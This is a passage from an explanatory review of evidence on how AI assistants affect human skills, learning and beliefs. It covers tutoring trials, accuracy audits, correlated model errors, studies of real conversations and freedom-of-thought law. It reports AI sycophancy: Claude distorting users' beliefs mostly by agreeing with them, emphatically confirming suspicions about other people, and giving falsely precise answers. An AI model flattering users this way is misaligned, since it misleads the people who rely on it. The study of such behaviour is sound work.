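Doctors may also be using their attention differently. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the Polish study's title, call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths may spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They think this is dangerous only if doctors can't cope when the AI is missing or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off.

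### Why tutoring trials disagree

Randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 found a clear gain, a small gain and a loss. Google DeepMind reported in June that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a year of normal progress and would move a typical student up to about the 60th percentile. In October, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* reported that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in a trial involving 30 instructors at an American university. That would move a typical student down to about the 36th percentile.

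*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Randomly chosen students used the practice website Khan Academy during their daily remedial mathematics sessions. The site included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students without giving them answers. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as other studies have found for Khan Academy without AI.

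The Tennessee trial may show little about AI, because students seldom used the tutor. Nearly all of them tried it at least once, but "engagement was thin", according to LA School Report. In another AI tutoring programme it describes, students averaged two to five minutes a week instead of the expected hour. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for keen students who want a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

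How much students practise can matter more than whether they have AI. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) found that supervision raised students' use of Khan Academy in India from about 7 to 47 minutes a week. Their mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks, a larger gain than in the Sierra Leone trial. Teachers led the lessons in Sierra Leone too, so some of the gain there may have come from well-organised practice. To isolate the AI tutor's contribution, researchers would need to compare those lessons with equally well-organised ones without AI.

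AI may also help more when students have to keep working. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested AI tutoring alongside a rule that students practise until they get three answers right in a row. The rule alone did not improve performance on a delayed test. Combining it with AI tutoring gave the most encouraging results, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly involved material from the first exercise.

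These trials and the Turkish one fit the explanation that AI harms learning when it replaces work students would otherwise do, and helps when it gets them to do more or better work. The university result would fit if students there used the tutor to avoid studying, but that is a guess. Final grades can also include coursework, so they may not measure unaided performance.

### How long the effects last

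Liu et al. and Bastani et al. tested people so soon after they used AI that the losses they found may have been temporary. There is less evidence on whether weakened abilities stay weak than on whether changed opinions last. Liu et al. cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui that found lasting harm to performance after undergraduates used AI for coursework. Its title describes it as a test of knowledge retention, so it probably measured how much students learned and remembered, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

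*PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, describes another sign of lasting harm. Researchers analysed 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. The long time span makes this evidence useful, but students were not randomly assigned to use ChatGPT, so other changes may have contributed.

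Of these studies, the Norwegian one appears to have followed people longest after they stopped using AI. Its examinations without AI took place, on average, about four months after those with AI for experienced doctors and about six months after them for inexperienced doctors. It found no significant loss. None of the studies convincingly shows that people permanently lost a skill they had before using AI, though one study of 13 doctors can't rule out such a loss in other skills or after years of use.

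### Calculators, satellite navigation and search engines

People have worried about earlier tools too, and van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilot. On this view, people can safely let a skill fade if a reliable tool replaces it and they use the time it saves for something better. In the essay study, people who searched the web could quote their essays about as well as those who used no tools, which gives some support to the comparison with search engines.

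But earlier tools had drawbacks too. Budzyń and colleagues cite research showing that heavy use of automation weakened airline pilots' manual flying skills. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Sandra Grinschgl and others in which handing part of a task to a device improved performance but weakened memory.

AI can also take over more of a task than calculators and search engines do. Someone who uses a calculator to work out a restaurant bill still has to decide what to add and divide, and someone who searches the web still has to choose a page and find the answer in it. A chatbot can do all of this from a photograph of the bill or a copy of the question. Liu and colleagues argue that even skills a calculator can replace, such as working with fractions, matter because students need them to learn algebra.

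Satellite navigation is closer to a chatbot, because a driver can follow every instruction without learning the route. But if the directions are wrong, she finds out when she arrives at the wrong place. Chatbot users often don't find out this way, so they depend more on their own ability to notice mistakes.

The ability to notice an AI's mistakes may matter more than a small loss of skill. In the earlier example, a person checks 10,000 answers from a machine that is right 90% of the time, and ends up with 9,215 right answers. If the person's own accuracy falls by six points, the size of the loss in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the total falls to 9,158. If their accuracy stays the same but they notice only 20% of the machine's errors instead of 50%, the total falls to 9,005, just five more than with no checking. The experiments on fractions, reading and school mathematics measured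 how well people solved problems alone, but not whether using AI made them worse at catching its mistakes.

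## Surveys and records of everyday use

In most of the experiments, researchers decided how often the AI was wrong. In daily life, the error rate depends on which assistant people use and what they ask it, and the harm depends on whether they check the answers. Audits, surveys and records of real conversations give some idea of each.

### How often assistants get things wrong

The best-known audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

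The 45% includes answers with problems other than accuracy. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a link that did not support the claim (31% of answers), while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini raised the total, with a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together. The broadcasters told the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible and then graded the answers themselves, so the graders had a stake in the outcome.

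The rate of problems varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants had also improved. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

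The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In a newer and larger audit, the company Forum AI tested four chatbots on politics, the economy, health and other topics. *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of 12,542 answers. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Many of the errors were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars.

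AI judges graded these answers. Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time, so some of the reported errors may be false alarms. But ChatGPT's reported error rate was 9%, so the judges can't have wrongly flagged much more than a tenth of its correct answers.

Forum AI also said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain factual errors, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Only four chatbots were tested, so this pattern could largely reflect differences between them. ChatGPT made the fewest errors, although it cited foreign state-controlled media in 51% of its answers on foreign policy. Claude had the best sources on average but made many errors, so a reader who chose between the two by their sources would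 have picked the less accurate one.

Other tests give a more mixed picture. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports reliable answers to many of them, but also outdated figures and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. The consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT gave confident advice without noticing the mistake, as Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?*

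The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026). In a 2026 survey of nine countries, 57% of respondents had seen or used such AI answers in a search engine in the past week, *AI is becoming an information gateway* reports (Simon, 2026).

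### When different assistants make the same mistake

Checking one assistant's answer against a second assistant's helps only if the two tend to make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes differ, using existing records of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another set, with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

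Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people's mistakes would also match more often than chance. But the reason the mistakes match doesn't matter to someone seeking a second opinion. Mistakes matched more often among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even those from different companies. As assistants improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of those that remain.

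An example shows how much this weakens a second opinion. Suppose two assistants each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both give the same wrong answer 0.33% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓) and both are right 81% of the time. When they agree, they are wrong about 0.4% of the time.

Suppose that two assistants are each wrong 10% of the time, that when one is wrong, the other is wrong half the time, and that two wrong answers match 60% of the time. Both then give the same wrong answer 3% of the time (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6), and both are right 85% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 3 ÷ 88, or about 3.4%. That is lower than the 10% risk with one assistant, but about eight times what a user would expect if they assumed the assistants' errors were independent.

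Asking many more assistants may not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 98% of questions even if each model was right on only 75%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a user cannot know which one.

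Forecasts of future events seem to have the same problem, though the evidence is harder to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But part of this correlation comes from how Spiro measured error, as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every event slightly different probabilities near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be about 50 percentage points too high when an event didn't happen and about 50 too low when it did.

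Models differ in how much their errors overlap. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini, while those of a group of other models had an average correlation of 0.90. Whether consulting a second assistant helps therefore depends on which two a person uses and what they ask.

Because models share errors, text from different models can also be little better as evidence than copies of one model's text. Even if the recipe comment and the newsletter came from two other models, they would give the grapefruit man little new evidence if all three models had learned the several-hours rule from the same old web pages.

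### Whether people check

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries. A third of respondents said they consistently clicked through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28% said they rarely or never did. This is hard to reconcile with the finding, mentioned earlier, that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI Overview click on a link to verify it. If a third of people clicked on even one answer in ten, the overall rate would be above 3%. Perhaps people overestimate how often they click, or remember only the questions that mattered to them.

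People who use chatbots for news may check sources more often than the click-through rate for the whole population suggests. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that across 27 markets, 4% of people always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines. Only 9% of people in those markets used chatbots for news, so roughly four in nine of these users say they click through regularly. Those who do are also more likely than search users to say they want to verify the news. These figures are also self-reported, and people who use chatbots for news tend to be unusually interested in news.

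A low click rate doesn't prove that people accept answers blindly, because they may know enough to judge an answer or may search again instead of following the link. In 45 markets, a third of those who use chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was. This could help people who would otherwise not check, but using one chatbot to check another is a weak test if both make the same mistakes.

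In the nine-country survey that Simon describes, about three quarters of the people who asked AI for facts or advice said they trusted its answers. Some of this is selection, because people who distrust AI are less likely to use it. But when asked why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

### Records of real conversations

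Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, so researchers have also studied the conversations themselves. The largest such study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, employs some of the researchers.

Language models sorted the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on three scales: the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, to replace their moral judgements, and to take over decisions that involve their values. On the first scale, confirming a delusion or inventing information counted as severe, while failing to correct a minor factual error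 counted as mild.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. The rates for moral judgements and for actions were lower, but both were above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness, compared with under 1% of those on software.

These ratings describe a conversation's potential for harm, so Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures miss anyone who later regretted following Claude's advice but never returned to mention it.

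When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them, not by inventing facts. The next most common way was to give precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. For instance, someone who suspects that a colleague is plotting against her might describe a few odd incidents and receive an emphatic confirmation. Experiments with planted factual errors don't capture this, though the experiments on sycophancy come closer.

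The very low rates are sensitive to small classification errors. If Opus wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 0.05 percentage points of the 0.076% rate. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on conversations a human rated "severe".

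Opus may also have missed many ordinary mistakes. If it made the same mistake of treating grapefruit juice as safe after a gap of several hours, it would rate the man's conversation as accurate. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models grading other models overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Forum AI's judges could have the same weakness. The study of Claude is therefore better evidence about delusions and flattery than about factual errors, and its low rates don't contradict the much higher error rates in the news audits.

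### Asking an assistant to decide

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how people phrase personal questions. It counted a question as "oracle" use if the person asked the AI for a judgement, decision or finished message, and as other use if they asked for help producing one. The examples in this table are adapted from the paper.

| Task | Oracle use | Other use |
|---|---|---|
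| Understanding people | Does this text mean she's upset? | How else could I read this text? |
| Judging right and wrong | Was my manager unfair to me? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing what to do | What should my fitness goals be? | How do people set fitness goals? |
| Writing to people | Write a text saying I can't come | Make my draft warmer |

The researchers recruited 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. The participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool that labeled the messages using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then shared the labels with the researchers but not the text. The histories contained 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. On a test sample with nine possible labels, Gemini's labels matched those of each of two human annotators nearly three quarters of the time, about as often as the annotators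 agreed with each other.

The odds that a given person's personal question was an oracle use rose by 40% a year. Someone who phrased half of their personal questions this way one year would phrase about 58% of them this way the next. People also sent about twice as many messages each year. But oracle use did not clearly grow as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the AI to write fewer personal messages for them. Its share of all messages did not rise significantly in WildChat either, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

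The word "oracle" suggests that people defer to the answer, but the phrasing of a question can't establish how much they do. Someone can ask a friend whether a text message sounds upset without intending to believe whatever the friend says. In WildChat and another public collection, more than 90% of personal questions about understanding people or judging right and wrong counted as oracle use, which may mostly reflect how people normally talk. The study measured what people asked for, and finding out whether they deferred would require a record of what they thought or did afterward.

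Participants had underestimated how often they used AI this way. After seeing their results, they often said they were surprised and dissatisfied and would do it less. If autonomy means self-government, a habit that people didn't know they had, and reject once they see it, is a better sign of lost autonomy than the number of questions they ask. However, the tool described the two kinds of use as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would say they prefer the first.

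The assistant's behaviour may encourage the habit. In data from another study, with 1,015 participants, people who had used sycophantic or biased models made more oracle requests. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

### Surveys of critical thinking

Cheng and colleagues' participants misjudged how they used AI, so there is reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much they think while using it. In one of the best known, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more.

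That pattern could be harmless. A worker who asks an AI to fix the grammar in a memo has good reason to be confident in it and little to think critically about. The pattern would be a problem only if people also stopped thinking critically about tasks the AI was likely to get wrong, and workers' own accounts can't establish whether they did.

Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, among 299 STEM students, those who trusted generative AI more and used it more routinely reported less reflection and critical thinking in their coursework. In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found a correlation of −0.68 between using AI tools and critical thinking, so heavier users tended to score much lower.

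Gerlich's result fits three explanations, which could all be partly true. Using AI may weaken critical thinking, because people practise it less. People who already think less critically may use AI more, because they find working things out tedious or doubt their own answers. Or something else, such as age, may affect both. Younger people in the survey used AI more and had lower critical thinking scores, which could be the case even if neither caused the other.

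The size of the correlation helps somewhat in choosing between them. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.68 means that the half of people who use AI most score about 1.1 standard deviations below the other half. That is about three times the largest loss in the randomised tutoring trials described earlier, which was 0.37 standard deviations in the American university trial. Years of use might do more harm than one course, but AI use seems unlikely to have caused the whole gap.

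A single outside factor is also unlikely to explain the whole correlation of −0.68 between AI use and critical thinking. If one factor explains a correlation completely, the correlation equals the product of that factor's correlations with the two measures. To produce −0.68, age would need correlations of about 0.82 in size with both AI use and critical thinking, which is extremely high for a survey. If both were 0.6 in size, age would explain −0.36, or about half. Several factors together could explain more, and so could the questionnaire, if people who see themselves as independent thinkers tend to report less AI use and better thinking habits.

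Following the same people over time could show whether heavier AI use came before or after a fall in critical thinking. Even then, a new job or a stressful year might cause both. Only random assignment reliably rules out such explanations, and the randomised studies of unaided performance have so far covered hours or months, not years.

### Comparison with the laboratory

Surveys and records of everyday use, like the experiments, show that people often don't check AI answers. If the figure of fewer than 1% is typical, people check even less in everyday use than in the online experiment with links, where they opened a source for about a quarter of their answers. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that people check less when they trust the AI more, and that they like being agreed with.

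The studies differ most in how often the AI was wrong. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people who consulted it adopted about 73% of its wrong answers. If people treated the answers in Forum AI's audit the same way, they would accept an error in about 7 of every 100 answers from ChatGPT and 31 of every 100 from Grok. This estimate is rough, because a reader may never notice or remember a date that was off by a day, but it shows that the choice of assistant can matter more than whether the user is slightly more or less careful.

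People can also learn a good deal from assistants that sometimes make mistakes. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) gives its main finding in its title. For most users, the fair comparison is with what they would otherwise have read, and web pages found through search also contain errors.

It is less clear whether assistants' mistakes have spread to the beliefs of large groups. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The group's forecasts moved slightly towards those of the language models, but no further than would be expected if both were moving towards the truth. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

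It was also a very early test. Spiro compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only about two months. Metaculus users had little reason to defer to the three models, because their own combined forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of any of the models.

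## Freedom of thought in human rights law

Deciding whether an influence on someone's thinking wrongs them requires a rule about which influences are illegitimate. The most obvious source of such a rule in international human rights law is the right to freedom of thought, which the United Nations recognised in 1948 but courts have hardly ever used.

### What the treaties protect

The right first appeared in Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration isn't a treaty, but Article 18 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) made the right binding on states that ratify the Covenant. Both articles give everyone "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion", and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights uses the same words.

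The Covenant treats having a thought differently from acting on it. States may limit only the freedom to "manifest" a religion or belief, for example through worship or teaching. Any limit must have a basis in law and be necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's fundamental rights. Article 19 similarly protects everyone's right to hold opinions "without interference", but allows states to restrict what people say or publish for reasons such as public health or national security.

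States can also suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but Article 4 forbids them from ever suspending certain rights, including those in Article 18.

| Freedom | Can a state limit it in normal times? | Can a state suspend it in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| To think and believe | No | No |
| To manifest a religion or belief | Yes, if necessary | No |
| To hold opinions | No | Article 4 does not rule it out |
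| To express opinions | Yes, if necessary | Yes, if strictly required |

Suppose that during an epidemic, a woman believes drinking bleach cures the disease. A state may stop her from advertising bleach as a cure, because other people could poison themselves. But it may not fine her for her belief or make her tell an official whether she holds it.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors how states apply the Covenant, supports this reading in its *General comment No. 22* (1993). It wrote that Article 18 allows no "limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought, which covers all matters, including non-religious ones. It described the right to hold opinions as equally unconditional. In *The right to freedom of thought* (2023), O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues interpret the European Convention the same way, because it too mentions limits only on manifesting a religion or belief.

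### Why thought has absolute protection

René Cassin, the French delegate who helped draft the Universal Declaration, feared that states could erode freedom of thought indirectly, for example by requiring everyone to profess an official belief while leaving their private thoughts alone. He therefore wanted the protection to be unconditional.

Absolute protection is also easier to justify for thoughts than for speech, because a thought that someone never voices or acts on doesn't affect anyone else. O'Callaghan and Shiner, in *Mapping and Implementing Legal Protection of the Right to Freedom of Thought*, describe another argument, which influenced the drafters of the US Constitution. People can't control their thoughts the way they control their actions, so punishing them for their thoughts seems unfair as well as intrusive.

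These arguments work well against punishing people for their thoughts but less well against influencing those thoughts, because influence usually comes from another person who is speaking or writing and has a right to freedom of expression. Much of the disagreement about freedom of thought comes from this difference.

For centuries the right also seemed unnecessary. An English judge reportedly said in 1477 that nobody could put thoughts on trial, since "the Devil knows not the thought of man". O'Callaghan and Shiner think that brain-reading technology and hidden online influence have made it harder to assume that thoughts need no protection.

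### The four attributes in Shaheed's report

The first detailed study of the right at the United Nations came in October 2021, from Ahmed Shaheed, who was then its Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. Special Rapporteurs are independent experts, and their reports don't bind states. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, drew on 68 written submissions and on meetings with lawyers, psychologists, technology companies and others. He proposed four "possible attributes" of the right:

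- People should not have to reveal their thoughts.
- Nobody should punish them for their thoughts.
- Nobody should alter their thoughts in impermissible ways.
- States should create an environment that enables free thought.

The first attribute has the clearest legal basis, because the Committee's 1993 comment rules out compelling anyone to reveal their thoughts. The second has wide support, and Shaheed extends it to thoughts that the authorities have only inferred. If police detain a man because software labels him an extremist, they may violate his freedom of thought even if the software is wrong. The third rests mainly on the work of legal scholars, and Shaheed says it is uncertain what the fourth would require.

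Shaheed describes three ways that altering someone's thoughts might violate the right. Suppose officials want a teacher to stop believing the government is corrupt. They could coerce her by threatening to dismiss her. They could use a drug to change her brain chemistry without her free and informed consent, which Shaheed calls modification. Or they could manipulate her, for instance by secretly filling her news feed with stories chosen to play on her fears.

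Coercion is the best established of these in law. Article 18(2) of the Covenant forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have a religion or belief, and scholars argue that the ban extends to thought. The Committee has counted restrictions on education, medical care and employment as coercion, as well as threats of violence. Modification acts directly on the brain, so it can work even if the person isn't aware of any force or threat. Manipulation is the hardest of the three to define because it works through ordinary psychological processes, as honest argument does.

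### Telling manipulation from ordinary influence

People influence one another's thoughts all the time. Shaheed says that human rights concerns may not often arise when parents coax children to eat healthily, companies advertise or governments nudge citizens to become organ donors. He also points out that the Covenant's drafters did not want "coercion" to cover "moral or intellectual persuasion". Persuasion is therefore not in itself a violation, however successful it is.

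Shaheed suggests considering four factors case by case to identify manipulation. The table applies them to two invented examples, a campaign poster and a search engine that secretly favours one candidate.

| Factor | Campaign poster with the party's name on it | Search results secretly reordered to favour a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Consent: did the person freely agree to the influence, knowing what it was? | She didn't ask to see it, but can ignore it | She asked for results, but not for slanted ones |
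| Concealment: would a reasonable person notice it? | Yes | No |
| Unequal power: does the influencer use greater power to promote one view and exclude others? | No, because rival parties can put up posters | Yes, because the company controls the order and she can't change it |
| Harm: does it hurt the person, or aim to? | Probably not | Possibly, if she votes differently from how she would have after a fair search |

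The search engine is hypothetical, but this kind of influence could be powerful. The advance text of Shaheed's report *The Freedom of Thought* (2021) cites five experiments in the United States and India in which search rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more.

The factors can conflict. A primary school teacher has far more power than her pupils, and they never consented to her lessons, but good teaching isn't manipulation. Shaheed lets the weight of each factor vary by case. For content filters that influence children, the imbalance of power might matter most, while a parent's influence might be impermissible only if it caused harm. He doesn't say how many factors must be present, so two judges could agree on the facts and still reach opposite conclusions.

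Commentators also disagree about whether influence must be harmful to violate freedom of thought. Some use harm to distinguish manipulation from permissible influence, while others say that harm only makes manipulation worse. On the second view, a government that tricked people into a healthy habit by undermining their ability to decide rationally might violate their freedom of thought, even if they lived longer as a result.

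Whether an influence is concealed depends on what a "reasonable person" would notice. O'Callaghan and colleagues object that much of the information economy exploits people's irrational tendencies, often without their awareness, and that the law needs to recognise how unreasonable a reasonable person can be. If most people miss an influence, a test based on an unusually alert reader will give them little protection.

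Their most serious worry is about freedom of expression. When a newspaper's right to publish conflicts with a politician's privacy, a court can weigh the two because neither is absolute. Freedom of thought is absolute, so if a campaigner's speech violated a listener's freedom of thought, the listener would always win, however valuable the speech. A broad definition of manipulation could therefore make people afraid to argue forcefully. That would also harm thought, since people need to hear arguments to think.

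A court can't weigh an absolute right against other interests, so it has to settle any conflict when it defines the right. For example, it might decide that a political advert is too ordinary to count as manipulation, rather than that the advertiser's freedom of expression outweighs the voter's freedom of thought. Shaheed's four factors bring such weighing into the definition of manipulation. This makes the right easier to apply, but less absolute in practice than the treaty text suggests.

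### What counts as a thought

International law does not define thought. Shaheed reports that some believe the drafters left the term vague on purpose, so that its meaning could develop with science. The legal scholar Nita Farahany distinguishes thoughts, which have rich content, from emotions and preferences. Others reply that emotions are part of thinking because they incline people towards some conclusions over others. If Farahany is right, an app that changed only a user's mood might not affect that user's freedom of thought.

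It is also unclear whether thoughts can exist outside the head. Some scholars argue that a diary or a phone can be part of a person's thinking, and Shaheed mentions studies in which people with dementia used their phones as a substitute for memory. But if notes on a phone counted as thoughts, their protection would be absolute, so the police could never read them, even with a warrant in a murder case. Shaheed points out that the right to privacy already protects such material but allows exceptions.

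O'Callaghan and colleagues think Shaheed still relies too much on the idea, which they trace to the philosopher René Descartes, that thought happens privately inside the head. They cite the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that children first think aloud with adults and only later think silently. Adults also think aloud together, as when two friends work out a plan in conversation that neither had in mind beforehand. Someone who develops an idea by typing to an AI assistant could be doing the same. The law treats these exchanges as expression, though a psychologist might call them thought.

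In the 2025 Cambridge handbook on freedom of thought, Simon McCarthy-Jones and Joel Walmsley propose a compromise that would give absolute protection to thinking outside the head if it concerns self-government, and to thinking aloud with others if it aims at the truth. The handbook's editors, O'Callaghan and Shiner, find the idea innovative but doubt that it would work in practice, because speech immediately affects other people's rights. A court would also have to judge whether the people in a conversation were really seeking the truth.

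### Why there are so few cases

International courts have had chances to clarify the right, but have usually decided cases on other grounds. According to Shaheed, the Human Rights Committee has twice found a violation of freedom of expression and then decided it didn't need to examine freedom of thought. He says the European Court of Human Rights also avoids the issue, as in *Riera Blume v Spain*. The applicants complained that Catalan officials had helped to hold them in a hotel so that others could persuade them to leave a suspected sect. The Court ruled on their right to liberty and didn't separately examine the attempt to change their beliefs.

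This is a sensible way to decide a single case, since unlawful detention is much easier to prove than unlawful influence on thought, but it leaves the right undefined. Benziger (2024), in *The right to freedom of thought under the European Convention on Human Rights*, found no case before the Court with a claim based on freedom of thought as such, and linked this partly to uncertainty about what the right covers. Courts can't define the right until someone brings a claim that relies on it, which lawyers have little reason to do while it remains undefined.

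The lack of guidance also affects national law. *The right to freedom of thought in the United Kingdom* (Shiner, 2025) reports that British law protects the right only piecemeal. According to *The right to freedom of thought under the American Convention on Human Rights* (Shiner and Colnago, 2025), courts in the Americas have treated freedom of thought as just one dimension of freedom of expression. The convention puts both freedoms in one article, and Shaheed notes that it does not seem to protect thought absolutely.

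Of the 18 countries in the Cambridge handbook, only Japan and Colombia have courts that have spelled out what the right to freedom of thought protects. Japan's Supreme Court recognises at least four violations: compelling someone to have a thought, prohibiting a thought, forcing someone to confess to a thought, and compelling someone such as a teacher to indoctrinate others. But in Japan the right doesn't cover all mental activity.

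Colombia's Constitutional Court gives the broadest protection against influence on thought. In 2022, it held that neither the state nor third parties may interfere with a person's cognitive processes, so the right also binds private companies and individuals. By contrast, the constitutions of Zambia and Mauritius protect freedom of thought but allow limits on it, and let people consent to someone hindering it.

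Spain's Constitutional Court has come close to ruling on manipulation. According to Shaheed, it held that political microtargeting, which uses personal data to tailor messages to individuals or small groups, threatened the constitutional principle of "ideological freedom". Scholars interpret this principle as a mix of freedom of thought and freedom of opinion.

*How does the law protect our thoughts?* (O'Callaghan and Shiner, 2025), a summary of the handbook, concludes that the right prohibits at least five things. Four are close to the Japanese list or to Shaheed's first two attributes: imposing thoughts through compulsion or indoctrination, forbidding or punishing them, forcing people to disclose them, and investigating them too intrusively. The fifth is "impermissible manipulation", but calling it impermissible doesn't help a court decide which manipulation to forbid.

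### Whether states must help people think

Shaheed's fourth attribute would give states a duty to act, as well as a duty not to interfere. Humanist groups told him that critical thinking is a skill people need to learn, and a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights has argued that people can't think freely without the necessary information. On this view, a state that left its citizens uneducated and uninformed could violate their freedom of thought even if it didn't threaten or deceive anyone.

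Others warned Shaheed that governments could use such a duty as an excuse to control information. A government that may decide what counts as healthy thinking can present almost any indoctrination as help. In one of Shaheed's own examples, China has reportedly promoted the detention of Uyghurs in re-education camps as a way to wash their brains of "extreme religious ideologies".

Some duties carry less of this risk. In a case from Kyrgyzstan, a man asked for official statistics on the death penalty, and the Human Rights Committee found that freedom of "thought and expression" includes access to state-held information. A duty to publish statistics gives a government little control over what people conclude from them. Shaheed also notes that states already have duties under other rights, such as the right to education, that would help people think freely. A separate duty may therefore add little,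 except where those other rights leave a gap.

### From a report to enforceable rules

O'Callaghan and colleagues welcome Shaheed's report but describe its recommendations as "aspirational". Shaheed asks states to review their laws and consult the public, although few countries hold such consultations even on better-known rights. He also asks technology companies to examine whether their products infringe freedom of thought, but this request relies on UN guidelines for business that nobody can enforce. The Covenant places its duties on states, so a person who believes a company has manipulated her usually has to rely on national law.

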